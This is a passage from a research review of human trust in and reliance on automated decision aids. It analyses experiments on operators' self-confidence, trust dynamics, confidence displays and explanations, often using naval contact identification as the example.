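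Patton tested the comparison in a task closer to naval work. Participants steered a ship among other vessels on a screen. One of these vessels was either hunting the ship or shadowing it, and participants had to identify the vessel and say which it was doing. An aid highlighted suspicious vessels, and after practising with and without it, participants could choose whether to turn it on.

In the first version of this task, 50 people were right 26% of the time unaided and 43% with the aid. Although those who did badly unaided had the most to gain from the aid, they did not use it more than others did (the correlation between unaided accuracy and use of the aid was 0.007). Some people kept refusing it even though accuracy without it was below 20%.

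A second version, with 86 people, measured self-confidence at each level of difficulty. Self-confidence had a correlation of 0.34 with unaided accuracy, so people had a rough idea of how well they were doing. Trust minus self-confidence had a correlation of 0.32 with use of the aid, compared with −0.28 for self-confidence alone and 0.12 for trust alone. The difference therefore predicted use better than trust did, but only slightly better than self-confidence, and it explained about a tenth of the variation in use. Subtracting one rating from another also combines the errors in both. Patton asked people directly whether they or the automation were better at the task, but the answers predicted use less well (0.24).

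Many people in these experiments were new to the task, and Raees and Papangelis found novices in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. Experts may know their own limits. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI agents. On some questions, the human players first agreed on an answer, then saw suggestions from two agents with explanations and confidence scores before giving a final answer.

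Teams and agents did better together than either did alone. The teams made few mistakes in using the agents, but underreliance was more common than overreliance. They missed 3.9% of opportunities to benefit from a correct suggestion, and wrong suggestions misled them 1.7% of the time. When a team's first answer was wrong and one of the agents agreed with it, underreliance rose to 64.5%. More skilled teams were especially prone to this, which Gor and colleagues attribute to overconfidence in their first answers.

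A strong team's mistake differs from that of the weak operator in the example, who misjudges their ability in general. A strong team is usually right to prefer its own answer, though doing so will sometimes lose it a point. It errs when it trusts a particular answer as much as its overall record deserves. The agents' confidence scores gave teams little help, because they were barely better than chance at showing who was right when a team and an agent disagreed.

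The same players made better decisions when they could judge an agent by its record. An agent could answer quick-fire questions without consulting its team. Because a wrong answer could lose the team points, teams could silence agents they distrusted. The agent's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether a team silenced it. Eight of the nine teams gained from silencing agents, and together these teams achieved 79% of the improvement possible with perfect foresight. The ninth, a strong team, silenced its agents too readily and lost the points they would have won.

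### Separating the rules

Testing the rules against each other requires changing people's self-confidence without changing their trust in the aid. Part of Patton's last experiment came close to this. The same 41 people chose whether to use the aid when the screen showed two other vessels and again when it showed fifteen. Their trust in the aid hardly changed, from 3.20 to 3.21 on average, but their self-confidence fell from 3.31 to 2.43. Their use of the aid rose from 45% to about 70%.

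The comparison rule explains that rise, while a fixed threshold does not, since the aid seemed no more trustworthy than before. But people may also have switched on the aid to save effort, because fifteen vessels are more work to watch than two. In Patton's analysis, the number of vessels still predicted use of the aid after controlling for self-confidence, so effort or something like it probably played a part.

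A better experiment would keep the number of contacts the same and vary the quality of the sensor data operators see, so that their unaided accuracy was about 60%, 80% or 95%. The aid would be right 85% of the time throughout. After each block, operators would estimate their own accuracy and the aid's, then choose whether to rely on the aid in the next block. If they follow the threshold rule, their choices should change only when their estimate of the aid's accuracy changes. If they follow the comparison rule, they should stop relying on the aid when they start to rate their own accuracy above the aid's.

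Some operators should start with the clearest data and others with the poorest, because people who are slow to switch would otherwise appear to have a higher or lower standard than they do. The researchers could also give some operators feedback that makes them seem better or worse than they are, and correct the feedback afterwards. This would change *m* without changing the operators' skill or the work.

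Even then, self-confidence and trust might not stay separate. Lee and See cite a study of a navigation aid in which errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were confident of finding their own way. The comparison rule explains the larger drop in reliance but not the larger drop in trust. Perhaps drivers who knew the streets noticed more of the errors, in which case skill affects *c* as well as *m*.

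### Step or slope

Trust ratings usually change gradually. Lee and See report that a fault affects trust most strongly right away and less over later trials, a pattern an exponential curve fits well. Use of automation can change much more abruptly. In the orange juice experiment, people generally used automatic control for all of a four-minute trial or none of it. When Gao and Lee removed the margin θ from their model, the simulated operators switched between manual and automatic control far more than the real ones.

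Yet their simulation produced a smooth curve for the group as a whole. If *x* is trust minus self-confidence, the probability of using the automation was about

1 / (1 + e<sup>−5.13(*x* + 0.09)</sup>).

This gives average automation use of 61% when trust and self-confidence are equal, 95% when trust is 0.5 higher and 11% when it is 0.5 lower. Each simulated operator switched completely from one mode to the other, but random variation made them switch at different times, so average use changes gradually with the difference between trust and self-confidence.

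Some evidence suggests that trust falls quickly once reliability drops below a certain point, but that point varies between studies. Lee and See cite estimates of 90%, 70% and 60% reliability, and conclude that no single level leads to distrust and disuse. This is consistent with Muir, who expected the level to vary between people. The estimates could also vary because people compared automation with themselves and some of the tasks were harder to do by hand than others, although the studies differed in other ways too.

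People might also combine the two rules, requiring a minimum level of competence before they consider an aid and, above that level, comparing it with themselves. Another of Patton's experiments suggests this. About 150 students twice had the chance to use an alert that told them when to dispatch a truck. Those who refused it both times trusted it less than the others, but trust did not differ significantly between those who used it once and those who used it twice. Self-confidence was highest among students who never used the alert, lower among those who used it once and lowest among those who used it twice. However, the students rated their trust after choosing, so those who refused the alert may have lowered their ratings to match their choice.

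Reliance on an aid that labels contacts is also a series of separate decisions. An operator might accept the aid's labels for contacts below a certain speed, such as slow merchant ships, and overrule them for anything faster. As the mix of slow and fast traffic changed, the share of labels she accepted would rise and fall smoothly, even if her trust in the aid and her confidence in herself stayed the same.

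## How operators differ in skill, experience and disposition

The case for designing around individuals depends on crew members differing in how much competence they require of an aid. People certainly react differently to the same aid, but this could have several causes. One operator may be better at the task than another, or may know more about the technology and where it tends to fail. Some people may also be more inclined than others to trust machines in general.

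In *Trust in Automation*, a review of 127 studies, Hoff and Bashir (2015) distinguish dispositional trust, a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, from trust that depends on the situation and trust that people learn from a particular system. Skill at the task changes *m*, the competence operators see in themselves, and knowledge of the technology changes *c*, the competence they see in the aid. Operators have different thresholds only if they differ in *t*, the competence they require. A trusting disposition might lower *t*, or it might raise *c* among people who have not yet seen the aid at work.

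### Cadets and civilians

In an experiment at the US Military Academy at West Point, wrong advice from an AI misled cadets less often than it misled civilians of similar age. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets with 702 members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The civilians had taken part in an earlier survey of 9,000 adults, which *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports.

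Participants used the wing taper, wing tips and tail of aircraft in pictures to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they saw only part of the aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, which the researchers described as either extensively tested and trained or still in training. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct.

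Kahn and colleagues then examined the AI's advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check it.

| | Cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not follow correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Followed wrong advice, modelled rate | 8.3% | 18.2% |

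The modelled rates of overreliance are higher because they count only trials in which the advice was wrong, whereas the 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all trials with AI advice, about half of which had correct advice. If exactly half of the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it in 20 of 258 trials, or 7.8%, and the public in 143 of 796, or 18.0%. The model gives nearly the same figures after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in AI. Its margins of error are fairly wide (4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public) but do not overlap.

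### Did both groups underrely equally?

The two groups' almost identical percentages probably do not measure reluctance to take correct advice, although Kahn and colleagues conclude from them that the groups were equally reluctant. If the AI was correct in about 258 of the cadets' trials, 229 refusals would mean that the cadets rejected nearly nine-tenths of its correct advice. The figure is probably this high because Kahn and colleagues count advice as followed only when a participant switched to it. A cadet who had already identified the aircraft correctly could not switch when the AI agreed, and the count apparently treats this agreement as a refusal.

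Practice scores allow a rough correction. If both groups were as accurate in the easier rounds as in practice, the cadets accepted correct advice that contradicted them about 29 times out of about 59, and the public about 78 times out of about 382. The cadets therefore rejected about half of the correct advice that could have helped them, and the public about four-fifths. This estimate could be well off, because accuracy may have changed under time pressure and the split between correct and wrong advice may not have been even. Still, the published percentages do not show that the groups underrelied equally.

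### Why the cadets did better

The most obvious explanation for the cadets' lower rate of overreliance is skill. There were only two possible answers, so the public's practice score of 52% was barely better than chance. Under the comparison rule, someone who is guessing has more reason to take advice than someone who is right 77% of the time. Consistent with this, people in the original nine-country survey who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

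The cadets' advantage remained after the model adjusted for practice scores, but the adjustment probably removed only part of the effect of skill, because five practice rounds are a crude measure of it. Someone who is right 77% of the time in the long run will get three or fewer out of five right about a third of the time.

More skilled operators also have more chances to be misled, because wrong advice can spoil only an answer that was right to begin with. The cadets probably started with more right answers than the public. Judging by practice scores again, wrong advice misled the cadets in about 10% of the trials where it could have, and the public in about 35%. The cadets' advantage looks larger on this measure than in the published figures.

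A more serious problem is that the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, after a large increase in the use of AI. Kahn and colleagues argue that the aircraft task does not depend on technological knowledge and that the average person still knows little about AI. Yet they also attribute some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI to the later date. By 2025 many civilians had seen chatbots make mistakes, and they might have been warier of an algorithm's advice too. Surveying a new group of civilians would settle this. Recruiting them all in the United States would also help, since the original 702 came from nine countries and the model does not adjust for nationality.

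Kahn and colleagues favour military education as the explanation, though they say they cannot prove it. One supporting result is that the cadets paid attention to what they were told about the adviser. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told it had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when told it was still in training. Members of the public changed theirs in 11.7% and 11.4% of cases, respectively.

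The experiment did not test errors of omission, because participants in rounds without advice gave one answer and moved on. A cadet who is good at rejecting a wrong label might still fail as the crew of the *Royal Majesty* did.

### Knowledge of the technology

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to be wary of it, those who know a little to be overconfident, and those who know a lot to understand its limits. They scored each of their 9,000 respondents from 0 to 1 on background in AI, combining familiarity, experience and a short quiz. In their model, the rate at which people changed their answer after AI advice rose from 20% at the lowest score to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% at the highest.

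The model behind this curve, with *b* as the background score and the other variables held constant, is

log-odds of switching = constant + 1.289*b* − 1.547*b*².

The curve peaks where *b* = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. Three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31, so most of them were on the rising side. The formula gives the 16% figure at a score of 1, but nobody scored above 0.86, where it gives about 19%. The unadjusted averages start to fall earlier, at a score of around 0.2, so the decline is not just a product of the formula. But the evidence about people who know a lot about AI comes from a small part of the sample, since only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both quiz questions correctly.

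The curve also shows reliance in general, because it counts switches to both correct and wrong advice, so more switching does not necessarily mean more overreliance. In this experiment, though, the advice was right only about half the time, so switching did not help anyone who could do better than chance.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets did well because they were further along this curve. The cadets' average background score was 0.41, compared with 0.25 for the matched civilians. But the fitted curve peaks very close to 0.41, so the cadets should have changed their answers slightly more often than the civilians. This comparison is rough because the later study weighted the parts of the score differently. The West Point model, which tested only for a straight-line relationship, also found no link between background in AI and following wrong advice. General knowledge of AI, at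 least as these questions measure it, probably does not explain the cadets' results.

In the nine-country survey, describing the algorithm as extensively tested made a substantial difference among people whose general trust in AI was above the median, but little difference among those below it. People may need a certain amount of trust in AI before evidence about a particular aid affects them. If so, a crew member below that level would be hard to persuade with test results.

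### Experienced professionals

Professionals whose job is to give advice can be reluctant to take it. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 people recruited online. Participants estimated a man's weight from a photograph and the probability of three events, one of which was Britain formally beginning to leave the European Union before July 2017. They could revise each estimate after receiving advice, which was the same for everyone. Some participants believed that the advice came from an algorithm, and others believed that it came from people.

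The researchers measured the weight each person gave to the advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Someone who first estimates 40%, receives advice of 20% and settles on 34% has given the advice a weight of 0.3, which is about average in research on advice. The professionals gave advice less weight than this, heavily discounting it whether it came from an algorithm or from people. The online participants gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from people.

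This reduced the professionals' accuracy. The two groups forecast about equally well when they thought the advice came from people, but the online participants did better when they thought it came from an algorithm. But this difference is based on only three forecasts, and the advice on one of them was poor. It gave a 12% chance of sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of 2016, and they were imposed two days before the deadline, so ignoring the advice would have helped.

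It is also unclear whether expertise caused the reluctance. The professionals were older than the online participants, and 67 of the 70 were men. Two of the four questions, estimating a man's weight and forecasting Tesla's car deliveries, were outside their field, and the main analysis combines all four. If the professionals discounted advice on the man's weight as heavily as advice on sanctions, the cause would be a general habit that had little to do with their skill at forecasting.

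Soldiers behaved similarly when two sources of advice conflicted. In *In Automation We Trust?* (2016), Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn describe a task in which participants choose one of three routes for a military convoy through a hostile city. A computer map of past bombings and insurgent activity favours one route, an intelligence officer on video recommends another, and neither supports the third. *Leading the Convoy* compares the choices of 126 students (average age 19) and 29 members of US special operations forces (average age 38). A significantly larger share of the soldiers than of the students chose the third route. A smaller share of the soldiers followed the map, but with so few soldiers this difference could easily be due to chance.

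The soldiers may have seen something in the map that the students missed, or they may have been overconfident. Without an independent measure of which route was best, it is impossible to tell whether they relied too little on the decision support. *Leading the Convoy* also reports that the soldiers perceived less risk and a lighter workload than the students, but its risk figures are doubtful. It gives the students' average risk rating as 4.52, with a standard deviation of 1.79. Pearson and colleagues, who also tested 126 students, report exactly those figures for dispositional trust, and an average of 3.08 for perceived risk.

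### Readiness to trust

Before choosing a route, the students in Pearson and colleagues' study answered ten questions about how trusting they were, including whether they believed in human goodness. Those with higher scores later reported more trust in both the officer and the map, though the relationship was stronger for the officer. A general readiness to trust therefore seems to extend to machines. In a command team, the operator most willing to accept the aid's labels may also be the most willing to accept a colleague's.

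Students who found the task more demanding trusted the map less, and those who thought the situation riskier trusted the officer more. Nobody controlled how demanding or risky the task felt to each student, so distrust of the map may have made it feel like more work, rather than the other way round. Dispositional trust, workload and perceived risk together explained only 23% of the variation in trust in the map.

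These ratings come from a single encounter with each source. Several experiments have instead recorded trust repeatedly and sorted people by how it changed.

### How trust changes with experience

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, found that a simple model predicted most people's trust well but failed badly for some. They divided participants into three types. "Bayesian decision makers" adjust their trust to the machine's record, and their trust settles with experience. "Oscillators" report trust that swings widely, and "disbelievers" report very little trust throughout.

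*Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) found the same types among 45 people who searched 100 simulated houses with advice from a drone. The largest of these experiments, in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024), had 130 participants. They used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while checking drone photographs for a person who counted as a threat. At the start of each of 100 trials, a detector announced "danger" or "clear". Participants could follow it without checking the photographs, or check them and neglect the circle. After each trial they learned whether the detector had been right and rated their trust in it.

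The model predicts trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

(α + *sw*) / (α + *sw* + β + *fv*).

Here α and β represent the good and bad experience of automation that a person starts with. The detector's successes and failures so far are *s* and *f*, and *w* and *v* are the weights the person gives to each success and each failure.

Chung and Yang classed 91 people as Bayesian decision makers, 25 as disbelievers and 14 as oscillators. With the average settings for each type, a detector that is right in 66 of 100 trials moves a Bayesian decision maker's trust from 0.64 to 0.66 and a disbeliever's from 0.18 to 0.15. The disbeliever starts with low trust and gives each failure about 15 times the weight of a success, while the Bayesian decision maker weights them almost equally. The two would still disagree about the detector after seeing the same record for any number of trials.

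The disbelievers' behaviour matched their low ratings. They followed the detector without checking in 18% of trials, compared with 42% for Bayesian decision makers, and checked the photographs in 78% of trials, compared with 51%. They averaged 963 points out of 1,500, less than the Bayesian decision makers' 1,082, mainly because the disbelievers let the circle drift.

The disbelievers' distrust may still have been reasonable, because the detector was wrong about a third of the time and anyone who looked at the photographs could improve on it. Checking lost them points because two-thirds of the available points were for tracking the circle. On a warship, a missed threat could matter far more than a neglected secondary task, so the disbelievers might be the most useful people on watch.

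The participants were mostly young adults (average age 22.6), yet nearly a fifth were disbelievers. If crews had the same proportion, about two in three five-person watches would include at least one disbeliever. Naval selection, training or long experience with a particular aid might reduce the proportion of disbelievers.

The three types are also less distinct than their names suggest. The researchers grouped people by their average trust (on a logarithmic scale) and by how far their ratings departed from the model's predictions. They used k-means clustering, which divides any set of data into a chosen number of groups, even if there are no natural gaps between people. Someone near a boundary could easily be assigned to a different type in another experiment.

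Personality is of limited use in predicting who will be a disbeliever. Bhat et al. and Chung and Yang both found that disbelievers had lower expectations of automation beforehand. Most of the other traits that distinguished the types differed between the studies, and a standard questionnaire on readiness to trust automation did not clearly separate the types in either study.

Chung and Yang also built a model that used seven traits to assign people to types, with 70% accuracy. Calling everyone a Bayesian decision maker would have been equally accurate, since 91 of the 130 participants were of that type. The model identified 88% of the disbelievers and all the oscillators, but only by misclassifying many Bayesian decision makers. Its accuracy may also be inflated by including people whose data helped to build it. The reported figures match exactly 22 of 25 disbelievers and 91 of 130 people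 overall, whereas a test group of 26 could not give exactly 70%.

### Thresholds and averages

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked officers what would make them trust a military AI system. In October 2023, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges each read about and rated nine imaginary systems, which varied at random in nine respects, including precision, purpose, degree of human control and the number of civilians killed. In an earlier account, *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) reports that the sample was nearly 100 officers and does not represent the US military as a whole.

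On a scale from 0 to 1, the officers' trust was 0.11 higher on average for the most precise systems than for the least precise. It was 0.09 lower for fully autonomous systems than for those that shared control with a human, and 0.31 lower when civilian deaths were highest than when they were lowest. Most of the scenarios described weapons and sensors in a large war, so the figures may not apply to an aid that labels contacts.

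In added comments, one officer seemed to set a high standard for a particular use, wanting precision "above 95 percent" from a strike system with no human to hold accountable. Another would "never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", which suggests that no level of performance would be enough for full trust. Officers also trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes, so the same person may require different levels of competence for different jobs.

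The averages cannot show whether officers have thresholds. Suppose 100 officers rate a less precise system and a more precise one, and average trust rises by 0.11. Every officer may trust the more precise system slightly more, or 11 may go from complete distrust to complete trust while the other 89 do not change. Only the second pattern would suggest a threshold between the two levels of precision, and only for those 11 officers. The experiment collected nine ratings from each officer while nine features changed at once, which is too little information about any individual to tell these patterns apart.

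Lushenko repeated the survey in November 2023 with nearly 500 university students training as officers. The students trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly if those systems contributed most to the mission. This could be because the students had lower thresholds on average, or because they had the same thresholds but thought better of AI.

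The West Point results have a similar limitation. Each participant received wrong AI advice only about once in the easier rounds, so a modelled rate of 18.2% among the public could mean that most people are occasionally misled or that a minority nearly always are. A commander would need to find the people concerned only in the second case.

Chung and Yang's 100 ratings per person provide much better evidence that individuals differ consistently. But each participant used a detector with a fixed reliability between 62% and 70%. Someone who distrusted it might have trusted one that was right 80% of the time. Bhat and colleagues' drone was right about 85% of the time, and some people still distrusted it. They may have required higher reliability, or, like the officer who would never fully trust AI, they may not have been judging the drone by its reliability.

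## Predictability and explanation

An operator who judges an aid strictly by its reliability may still have too coarse a figure in mind. An aid that labels 85% of contacts correctly may be excellent on merchant ships in a shipping lane and close to guessing on small craft near a harbour. She cannot tell from the overall figure when the aid is likely to be right, which she needs to know to decide about the contact on the screen.

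Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021) define trust calibration as the process by which people adjust their expectations of an automated system's reliability and trustworthiness. A person's trust can match an aid's overall capability and still be wrong for every specific situation. Someone who expects the aid above to be 85% accurate on all contacts is right about its average accuracy, but expects too little of it in the shipping lane and too much near the harbour. Lee and See use "resolution" to mean how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability.

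### What it is worth to know when

Suppose three-quarters of contacts are routine, and the aid correctly labels 95% of those but only 55% of the unusual ones. Its overall accuracy is then 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 55%, or 85%. The operator, working alone, correctly labels 80% of each kind.

If the operator compares only the overall figures, she will always rely on the aid and label 85% of contacts correctly, 5 points more than she would alone. If she relies on it only for routine contacts and labels the unusual ones herself, her accuracy rises to 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 80%, or 91.25%. Knowing when the aid is right therefore adds another 6.25 points without any improvement to the aid. This is possible because about 11 of the 15 errors the aid makes per 100 contacts fall among the 25 unusual ones.

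The operator does have to recognise unusual contacts. If she correctly sorts a proportion *q* of both ordinary and unusual contacts, her accuracy is 73.75% + 17.5% × *q*, which is better than always relying on the aid only when *q* is above about 64%. Sorting by coin toss would give her 82.5%, so an operator with no idea where the aid fails should accept all its labels, at least if all mistakes are equally serious. Most operators in the second British trial were in roughly this position, since they thought they knew the system's accuracy but were unsure whether it was predictable.

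People can learn where an aid fails if they get prompt feedback. In the quiz tournament that Gor and colleagues studied, teams silenced their AI agents up to 30% more on topics where the agents did badly, such as music and spatial reasoning. When two agents disagreed, the rate at which teams picked the correct one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. However, quiz players soon find out which answer was right, and naval operators often do not.

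### Camouflaged soldiers

Operators who cannot learn an aid's weaknesses from experience might learn them from an explanation. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports the best-known experiments on this. In three studies, students at Cameron University looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid also assessed each slide.

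The students initially considered the aid trustworthy and reliable, contrary to what Muir expected of people encountering a new system. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable. Explaining why the aid might err prevented this distrust. Students who received the explanation trusted and relied on the aid more, even when this was unwarranted.

So the explanation raised *c*, the competence the students saw in the aid, without changing the aid itself. This corrected their underestimate of a good aid but made them overestimate a poor one.

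Knowing why an aid errs can help if the reason also identifies the cases to doubt. Suppose an operator learns that an aid confuses shadows with people. She might then look twice at every slide with heavy shadow, or she might decide that the aid's last error was understandable and accept the next alarm. The students' extra reliance on aids that did not warrant it looks more like the second response. The British operator who trusted the system as long as he knew why it was wrong may have been doing the same.

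### Telling soldiers how reliable an aid is

A more direct approach is to give people the aid's error rate. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested this in a Canadian defence project, which Bryant (2009) summarises in *Combat Identification (15au)*. Their experiments simulated a device that helps a soldier avoid shooting friendly soldiers. An interrogator on the rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. A reply identifies the target as a friend, but the absence of one could mean an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder is not working.

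Earlier studies had measured reliance loosely, so Wang and colleagues borrowed a method from signal detection theory. It distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well soldiers tell enemies from friends, from response bias, which is how ready they are to shoot. Both are calculated from the proportions of enemies and friends that a soldier shoots at. The best possible bias depends on the aid, the mix of targets and the consequences of errors. The difference between this and a soldier's actual bias shows whether the soldier relies on the aid too much or too little.

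A simplified case shows why the best bias depends on reliability. Suppose half the people a soldier meets are enemies, who never reply, and half are friends. If a quarter of the friends' transponders fail, a silent target is four times as likely to be an enemy as a friend. If half of them fail, it is only twice as likely. The soldier also sees something of the target, such as a uniform or weapon, and should fire only if

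Shooting at a silent target has a lower expected harm than holding fire when the following inequality holds: (probability of that sight from an enemy) / (probability of that sight from a friend) > (odds that a silent target is a friend) × (harm of shooting a friend / harm of sparing an enemy).

If shooting a friend is ten times as bad as sparing an enemy, the right-hand side is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 with the better transponders and 0.5 × 10 = 5 with the worse ones. A soldier who still fires on evidence of 2.5 to 1 with the worse transponders is relying too much on their silence.

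In the experiment, participants had trouble estimating how reliable the device was. Those who believed it was more reliable trusted it more, and those who trusted it more relied on it more, but the link between belief and reliance was weak. When the researchers disclosed the true reliability, both trust and reliance became appropriate.

This strongly supports disclosure in a task where the operator can learn little else about the aid. A soldier cannot tell a broken transponder's silence from an enemy's, and so cannot learn to spot when the device is likely to be wrong. By contrast, an aid that labels contacts usually has patterns in its errors that an overall figure does not reveal. In the example of routine and unusual contacts, disclosure could take a sceptical operator from 80% to 85% but no further.

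### Displayed confidence

Many aids display a confidence score with each conclusion, which could in principle provide the missing information. If an aid showed 95% for every routine contact and 55% for every unusual one, the operator could use the scores to tell which conclusions were more likely to be right. If it showed 85% for every contact, the scores would be correct on average but would not help her make that distinction.

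People respond to an aid's confidence scores. Spain (2009) had 115 people look for hidden targets in simulated radar images with advice from an aid that varied in its confidence and in whether it counted as an expert or a novice. Both affected how far people trusted the aid and complied with it. Whether that is good depends on how accurate the scores are.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the AI's stated certainty seems to have affected participants' confidence in their own decisions more than the correctness of its advice did, though both effects were small. On a seven-point scale, the roughly 200 participants were about 0.25 points more confident when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low, and about 0.14 points more confident when its advice was correct than when it was incorrect.

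The quiz players largely ignored the agents' confidence scores. Gor and colleagues coded why teams revised their answers, and confidence scores accounted for 2.2% of decisions, compared with 54.8% for agreement between the agents. This was sensible, because the scores were a poor way to settle disagreements. Each agent produced its scores differently, so 93% from one was not comparable with 87% from another. Raees and Papangelis's review lists displays of AI uncertainty among the measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance, but bases this on one study.

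A display can also fail because people do not combine the score with the advice. Another experiment in Bryant's summary compared ways of showing the rifle device's reliability. People distinguished enemies from friends better when a symbol faded and broke up as reliability fell, and they relied on the device more appropriately when one display showed both the identification and its reliability.

### Reassurance and refutation

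An explanation can make a conclusion more believable without making it easier to check. The British prototype might label a contact as an aircraft and add that several sensor reports support the label. This may reassure an operator, but the explanation would read the same if the label were wrong. If the prototype instead cites a speed of 25 knots as its reason, an officer who knows that patrol boats go faster than that can use the explanation to reject the label at once.

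One question in the quiz tournament, for example, asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One agent used the right method but made an arithmetic error and answered carbon with 93% confidence. Another answered nitrogen with 87% confidence. Boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9, so the answer is element 7, nitrogen. Anyone who remembers those numbers can find the mistake in seconds, whatever the confidence score. The team had already answered nitrogen and kept that answer.

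Refutation requires knowledge that the operator has independently of the aid, and time to apply it. The naval operators, who seldom opened their system's explanations, often had the knowledge but not the time. Refutation also requires an explanation that follows the reasoning the software actually used, because finding no fault in a different argument is little evidence that the answer is correct.

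Gor and colleagues looked for features of the agents' explanations that predicted correct answers and features that predicted which explanations teams accepted. Signs that an agent had understood the question predicted correctness with 76% accuracy, and coherent reasoning with 72%. Teams were drawn to more superficial features, such as the presence of quotations, which predicted their choices with 70% accuracy. Whether the explanation rested on evidence in the question was the only feature that ranked in the top six for both. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues. Players can check such clues, but the citations themselves may not have caused the improvement, because agents that were good at a question may simply have cited more of them.

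Operators probably also judge advice better if they have formed a view before it arrives. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) showed 17 people a simulated view from a drone, with a coloured marker for the AI's judgement of whether an object was a target. When the AI was wrong, people were right 50.2% of the time if its feedback was instant and 61.1% if it was delayed. Baker and colleagues overstate the response to the instant marker by calling it "blind compliance", because there were only two possible answers and people who obeyed every wrong marker would have scored zero. The delayed AI was also more accurate, which complicates the comparison, but a more accurate aid should if anything be harder to resist. Delay is therefore a plausible cause of the difference, though the sample was small.

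### Whether explanations increase overreliance

Raees and Papangelis report that explanations have often caused overreliance in studies. They also list two common types of explanation as having no effect on appropriate reliance: those that show similar examples and those that show which features of a case mattered most.

In several experiments, explanations raised people's confidence but not their accuracy. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), Steyvers and colleagues found in experiments with 301 people that longer explanations from a language model made users more confident in its answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, then saw an AI's prediction, then an explanation of it. Their average confidence was 3.66 alone, 3.61 after the prediction and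 3.81 after the explanation. Accuracy did not improve further with the explanation and ended at 48.8%.

These results show that users' confidence after reading an explanation is a poor sign that the explanation has helped them. They do not quite show overreliance, because people can become more confident in an answer they would have given anyway, and accuracy would stay the same if explanations corrected as many answers as they made wrong.

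Explanations don't always affect confidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compared explanations of the AI's verdict, explanations of its uncertainty and no explanation. Confidence was practically the same in all three groups (5.70, 5.78 and 5.78 out of 7), and so were people's own ratings of how much they relied on the AI.

One reply to the case against explanations is that many of them take too much work to use. Raees and Papangelis describe research in which people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the value of getting the answer right, and overrely less when a mistake would have serious consequences. If checking an explanation takes as long as doing the task, a busy person will reasonably skip it and either accept the answer or ignore it. On this view, explanations should make answers easier to check. The measures that the review lists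 as having positive effects include deductive explanations, which apply a general rule to the case, much as STAMMER2's did, and "cognitive forcing", meaning designs that make people think about a case before accepting advice on it.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* cites work in which explanations improved people's decisions about what to delegate, because the explanations made it easy for people to see how the model's reasoning differed from their own. An officer who has used a contact's position to judge that it is a merchant ship gains more from learning that the aid used its speed than from a long defence of the aid's conclusion.

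Explanations may also help where the main problem is underreliance. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes experiments with a close replica of an AI system for military targeting. According to Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the 2,015 Israeli military personnel who took part were averse to the AI's advice, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and explanations reduced this aversion. Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, describes a stronger effect in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than from the AI, but more detailed information eliminated the gap.

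Closing the gap was an improvement only if the AI's recommendations were as sound as the officers'. Willingness to approve strikes does not show whether they were, because it measures acceptance and not whether people accepted the right recommendations. A commenter on Schneier's post noted that the article mentions reports of operators approving targets from Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza, in as little as 20 seconds. People may take more care in an experiment than during a campaign, but operators who approve targets that quickly may also be under pressure to keep up, whatever they think of the system.

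### Measuring appropriate reliance

To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers need to record what people would have decided without the aid. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer. The older measures leave out the first answer and count a case as overreliance whenever the advice and the final answer are both wrong, and as underreliance whenever the advice is right and the final answer is wrong.

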